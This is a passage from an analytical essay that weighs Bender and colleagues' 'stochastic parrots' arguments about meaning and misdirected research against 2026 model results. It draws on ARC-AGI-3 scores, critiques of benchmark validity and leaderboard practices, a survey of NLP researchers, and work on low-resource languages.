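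Bender and Koller had allowed for this kind of training. They imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asked to run a program. They say it could not, because it has never seen what any program does. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, provided the developer equips it to recognize and interpret them. Training that runs a model's code and rewards the model when the code passes the tests supplies much the same information.

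Gyges concludes that by their own standard modern models do have meaning. This goes too far, because they said only that a model could "conceivably" learn meaning from such data, to the extent that the data represent what people intend to communicate. A passing test shows what a program does, but much less about what someone wanted it to do. Gyges makes a stronger point in arguing that defenders face a choice. They can limit the argument to systems trained to predict strings, in which case it no longer covers the leading models, or they can add new premises to cover those models too.

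### Bender's replies in 2026

Bender answered critics in a May 2026 Medium post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. She says that "stochastic parrots" is a description, not an empirical hypothesis, so new results cannot refute it. She answers the objection that models write things nobody has written before by calling the new text a remix of the old. She accepts that models trained on images paired with text may meet the 2020 definition of meaning, though in an "extremely thin" way.

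The reply about description works for the phrase up to a point, since a metaphor has no error rate. But Bender also uses the phrase to make a claim that can be true or false. She told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* in June 2026 that it is meant to "make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding". In a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the models to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this empirical claim is false. In a 2024 study by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4 got 85.6 percent of ordinary inference items right, far more than it would have by guessing. She may mean that predicting text does not aim at truth. That is a better point, but it does not describe the later training that rewards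 correct answers.

The reply also does not cover the garden-path section, where Bender and her co-authors appeal to experiment, saying that careful changes to the test data can show that no understanding is taking place. A critic can consistently hold that failing such a test counts against understanding while passing it proves nothing, since a model might pass without understanding. But that critic then has no experimental evidence against a model that passes, and has to rely on the argument from form, with all its exemptions.

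The remix reply has force if a model copies whole paragraphs, but if the pieces are words or parts of words, everyone who writes English is remixing too. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the octopus thought experiment. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail because people keep saying new things, so they didn't expect a system that learned only from form to answer new requests correctly, even by remixing.

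Her concession about images is consistent with the 2020 paper, which called training on text combined with photographs or records of interaction an exciting avenue of research. A caption connects words to something outside language, though the connection can reasonably be called thin, since it says little about why anyone wrote the caption. But "thin" is a matter of degree. Once some models have a little access to meaning, researchers can ask how much they have and whether more training of the same kind would add to it, which are questions that "no access" had ruled out.

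Bender does not speak for her co-authors here, and their emphasis differs. Margaret Mitchell published her own post, *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (Mitchell 2026), two months earlier. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she separates language models from "AI systems", the larger products built around them, and says that the systems are not stochastic parrots. She argues that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so wrongly conclude that a fluent model is intelligent, which she calls "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* doubts that this was the phrase's original purpose, but the introduction to the 2021 paper does warn that people read meaning into text where there is none. Mitchell's point is sound, but it is weaker than the one in the garden-path section, because a model might still understand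 text even if its fluency doesn't prove that it does.

When Timnit Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that "magical machine gods don't exist", she was rejecting the story that technology companies are about to create a superintelligence. A person could agree with her and still think that a language model understands a request for a catapult.

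## Was the research effort misdirected?

Whether the research was misdirected depends on three separate questions: whether making language models bigger produced capable systems, whether the work taught researchers how language understanding works, and whether other research would have achieved more. Bender and colleagues raise doubts on all three, but answering one doesn't settle the others. For example, a field can build capable systems but learn little from them, or spend more than necessary to build them.

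### What scaling produced

The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models were a dead end. One benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. When it appeared in March, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on that setup and, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

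These scores depend a good deal on the software around the model. The adapted setup, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes most of an earlier model's score to the same two changes. Still, the rise on the standard setup alone is very large for eight months.

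ARC-AGI-3 deliberately avoids language, so it can't show that a model understands language, but Astra's play is still relevant to the argument. While playing, Astra wrote itself notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of moves. These notes described an unfamiliar game accurately enough for Astra to win it, even though writing them could be called manipulating form, which Bender and colleagues think is the only way language models succeed. With the adapted setup, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient.

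Mathematics provides a different kind of evidence, because spurious cues cannot explain a proof. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in its July post, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem. The conjecture is that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, one can choose loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. A cue works only when the right answers already exist and something in the wording of the items gives them away, as "not" did in the argument test. An open conjecture has no known answer to give away, and guessing that it is true is not enough, because the task is to produce a proof in which every step follows from the ones before it. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify those steps without knowing what produced them. The model may have recombined known techniques, but mathematicians do that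 too.

Language models' share of this success is harder to determine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Pre-training is the first stage, like BERT's training on books and Wikipedia, and reinforcement learning is later training that rewards successful outputs. Some systems also run code and use other tools. Critics can argue that predicting text was evidently not enough, which is close to what Bender and colleagues said, while defenders can answer that the later training starts from a model that already predicts text. The defenders have the better case on research direction, because the garden-path section asked whether the work brought the goal closer, and work on text prediction did so even though other methods had to be added later.

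Size alone deserves less credit. In *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) accept that larger models tend to do better even with the same design and data. But developers of the best-known models usually increased size and data together, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. They also cite results on SuperGLUE, where GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with a few examples in the prompt and a fine-tuned RoBERTa about one five-hundredth its size averaged 84.6.

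### What researchers learned about language

Karen Spärck Jones worried long before BERT that a system can work well without explaining anything. Bender and colleagues condense her concerns into three options for anyone who applies a language model to a task. Her paper *Language modelling's generative model* (2004) does not list the options in this form, and her view was more generous than their summary suggests.

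One option is to treat the task as a noisy channel, in which the input is a garbled version of some original text that the system must recover. This makes sense for speech recognition, since the speaker had certain words in mind. It is odd for translation, since someone translating Shakespeare into Turkish doesn't believe that Shakespeare wrote in Turkish and that the English is a corrupted copy. It is odder still for answering questions, because the person asking would already have to know the answer.

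Another option is to assume, usually without noticing, a false relationship between input, output and meaning. The appendix to Spärck Jones's note derives it for translation. If S is the source sentence, T the translation and M the meaning behind both, the best translation is the T that maximizes

Σ_M P(S | T, M) · P(T | M) · P(M)

Suppose that P(S | T, M) = P(S | T), which means that once we know the translation, the source adds no information about the meaning. The sum then reduces to P(S | T) · P(T), the noisy-channel formula. The assumption is wrong, because when a translator turns the French "tu" into "you", the English no longer shows that the speaker is addressing one person informally.

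But the formula holds without the assumption. By the rules of probability, the sum equals P(S, T), the probability of the two sentences occurring together, which always equals P(S | T) · P(T). Researchers can therefore use the formula without believing anything false about meaning. They can also train a model such as BERT to predict the answer directly from the input without any such belief. The assumption is a problem only for someone who offers the noisy channel as a theory of what translation is.

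The remaining option is to treat language models as "just some convenient technology" and give up on theoretical insight, which describes much of what happened after 2018. Spärck Jones's objection is that whatever explains the task is in the training data. A program can learn to summarize from thousands of texts paired with summaries, but somebody had to know what a summary is to collect the pairs, and we can't learn that from the trained program. But she also thought that if language models work on a task, they seem to capture "something" about it, "if not everything", a point Bender and colleagues leave out.

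Spärck Jones predicted that language models would reach a performance plateau, perhaps a high one, because they depend on the volume of data and work with averages. She was considering much simpler models, which mostly counted short sequences of words. Her forecast looks too pessimistic for the systems of 2026, though their developers no longer rely on text prediction alone. Her point about explanation holds up better, because building a model that summarizes well still doesn't produce a theory of summarizing.

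Studying the inside of a model can recover some of the missing insight. The findings on BERT's ability to match verbs to subjects, and on the similarity between networks trained on text and on images, show how much grammar and how much of the world's structure a learner can pick up from text, which linguists have good reason to care about. We learn much less from them about how a person understands a sentence. Outsiders also know little about how the newest systems work, which Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls disappointing "as a scientist".

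### What the benchmarks measured

Whether a high score should have guided research depends on the test's construct validity, or whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Raji and colleagues argue that GLUE could not measure general language understanding because its creators did not base it on an account of what such understanding involves. They collected about thirty proposed tasks in an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them mainly by practical criteria such as licensing, file format and room for improvement. The final set omits pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what a speaker means. It also mixes knowledge of English with knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit, so a single score cannot show which one a model has.

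Raji and colleagues also describe how a benchmark can narrow a field. In the 1960s, the focus on chess led AI researchers to concentrate on searching long sequences of possible moves and neglect other problems and methods. Later, many researchers competed to build the best classifier for a standard set of iris or mushroom data, with no apparent effect on the study of irises or mushrooms.

More recent evidence suggests that the weakness is widespread. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark can be valid even if its creators give no evidence of it, so these figures don't show that half are invalid. But Bean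 and colleagues list "misdirected research" among the consequences of poor validity. They give the example of exams written for students without calculators, which use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

Competition makes the problem worse. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In a controlled experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent lifted its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard and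 therefore an interest in the result, but the experiment still shows how a company can raise its ranking by training on the leaderboard's data.

Benchmarks that use real tasks have problems too. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix actual problems in open-source software, and top systems were scoring near 80 percent when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that the scores partly measured how developers had trained the models and the quirks of the testing software. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more cautious about benchmarks in general. It cites a study that found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks highly saturated, meaning they no longer separated the leading systems well, but adds that saturation doesn't prove a benchmark invalid.

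The best defense of benchmark-led research is consistent with nearly all of this. Shared tests became common in language technology in the 1980s in response to criticism that the field was too attached to theories that did not work. Everyone received the same training data, and a neutral evaluator scored the entries. Researchers who had once updated their results twice a year could eventually check an idea every hour. In face recognition, few groups had reported results on common data until a shared test made informed comparison possible for the first time.

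A benchmark can guide research without measuring understanding, as long as it ranks methods in roughly the right order. GLUE helped convince researchers that pre-training on large amounts of text was better than starting afresh for each task. They were right, even though BERT's scores on some of the datasets owed much to cues in the data rather than understanding. This defense of benchmarks is strong when one method is far ahead of another, but much weaker when a paper gains half a point on a crowded leaderboard. Bender objects most to chasing gains of that kind. Martin (2022) reports in *AI off the Rails* that Bender criticized the profession in a talk for rewarding fast, often superficial progress over slower, more robust research.

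Raji and colleagues would also keep benchmarks for concrete tasks, such as speech recognition and translation, but they would study broader abilities by other means, including error analysis and sets of test items that cover a skill systematically. The disagreement is over whether a collection of tasks can represent a general ability.

### What the alternatives might have achieved

The garden-path section offers little evidence about what researchers could otherwise have achieved. Since it names no "meaning capturing approaches", the closest candidates are systems that represent facts and rules in explicit symbols. Marcus, who has campaigned for such methods for nearly a decade, finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds symbolic models of the games it plays. He has a point about the value of explicit structure, but Astra produced its notation while playing, and nobody wrote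 the rules of each game into it by hand. The result is therefore better evidence for using symbols than for a research program in which people would have designed them.

The ARC Prize competition of 2026 is somewhat better evidence for alternatives to making models larger. Faisal reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56 percent, and that all the winning solutions are open source and can run offline. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 24.03 to 91.25 percent in a year. Small teams can evidently make rapid progress with clever methods. Whether this counts against large-scale training depends on how much the entries relied on models that a big laboratory had already trained.

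Many researchers shared the authors' doubts at the time. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people in the field for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), asking whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they expected to agree. Bowman, who criticized the garden-path section, was one of the organizers. The table gives both figures in percent, leaving out people who took no side.

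| Statement | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88 | 65 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72 | 58 |
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in the field | 17 | 47 |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51 | 49 |
| Text-only benchmarks can, in principle, measure understanding | 36 | 47 |
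| Researchers should make more use of insights from related disciplines | 82 | 53 |

The survey's 327 respondents had each recently published at least two papers at the field's main conferences, and they made up about 5 percent of those eligible. Americans were overrepresented, and 73 percent of respondents worked in academia. Within those limits, the survey shows that most researchers shared Bender and colleagues' complaint about benchmarks and that many underestimated how common this view was. It can't show that the majority was right, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge.

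The survey also suggests why the alternatives did not flourish. Although 82 percent of respondents wanted more from linguistics, cognitive science and similar fields, Michael and colleagues suspect that few people knew how to get useful results from such work. If they are right, the main obstacle was a lack of workable methods, and shifting time away from leaderboards might have produced less than Bender and colleagues hoped.

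The other loss that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" names, technology for more languages, is easier to examine, and the paper contains evidence on both sides. It notes that over 90 percent of the world's languages, used by more than a billion people, had little or no support from language technology. It also cites a study of a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. For four languages with little text, this model beat models trained on comparable amounts of data in a single language at tasks such as labeling parts of speech. Another cited study found that single-language models with a more specific design or additional data generally did better than the multilingual one. Pooling languages thus seems to help where text is scarce, but work on a single language seems to give better results where people can do it.

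Pre-training also made small, carefully labeled datasets more useful. In one study that Bender and colleagues describe, a model built on pre-trained word representations needed only 1 percent of the training data to match an earlier system that used 10 percent. But pre-training itself requires a lot of raw text, which many languages lack. These studies all predate 2021, so they don't show how well the models of 2026 serve such languages. They do show that work on large models and work on neglected languages did not simply compete for the same research time.

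The opportunity-cost argument is most persuasive when applied to each additional paper or dollar. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that one automated method of improving a translation system cost about $150,000 in computing for each gain of 0.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. A few laboratories' success with scaling doesn't show that such spending was worthwhile, or that the field needed so many papers applying BERT to one more test. If anything, the larger the share of progress that came from a few companies with huge resources, the less those papers can have contributed to it.

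Whether the effort was misdirected also depends on what the research was for. The garden-path section appeals to the field's own "long-term goals of general language understanding systems". By 2026, Bender said that AI was neither a worthwhile goal nor a feasible one. These positions are consistent, since one can criticize a field by its own standards without sharing them. The results of 2026 give researchers who wanted capable general systems a strong reason to think the effort went in a useful direction, but no amount of progress could show that to someone who thinks the goal is not worth having. Such progress could count more directly against her claim that the goal is infeasible, although ARC Prize itself does not describe Astra as artificial general intelligence.

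The 2021 paper also says that research should build technology whose benefits are at least evenly distributed or go mainly to the people historically most marginalized. A score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure this. Dhivehi is one of the paper's examples of a language for which nobody was building similarly large models, and judging whether its speakers benefit would require knowing what the new systems can do in Dhivehi.
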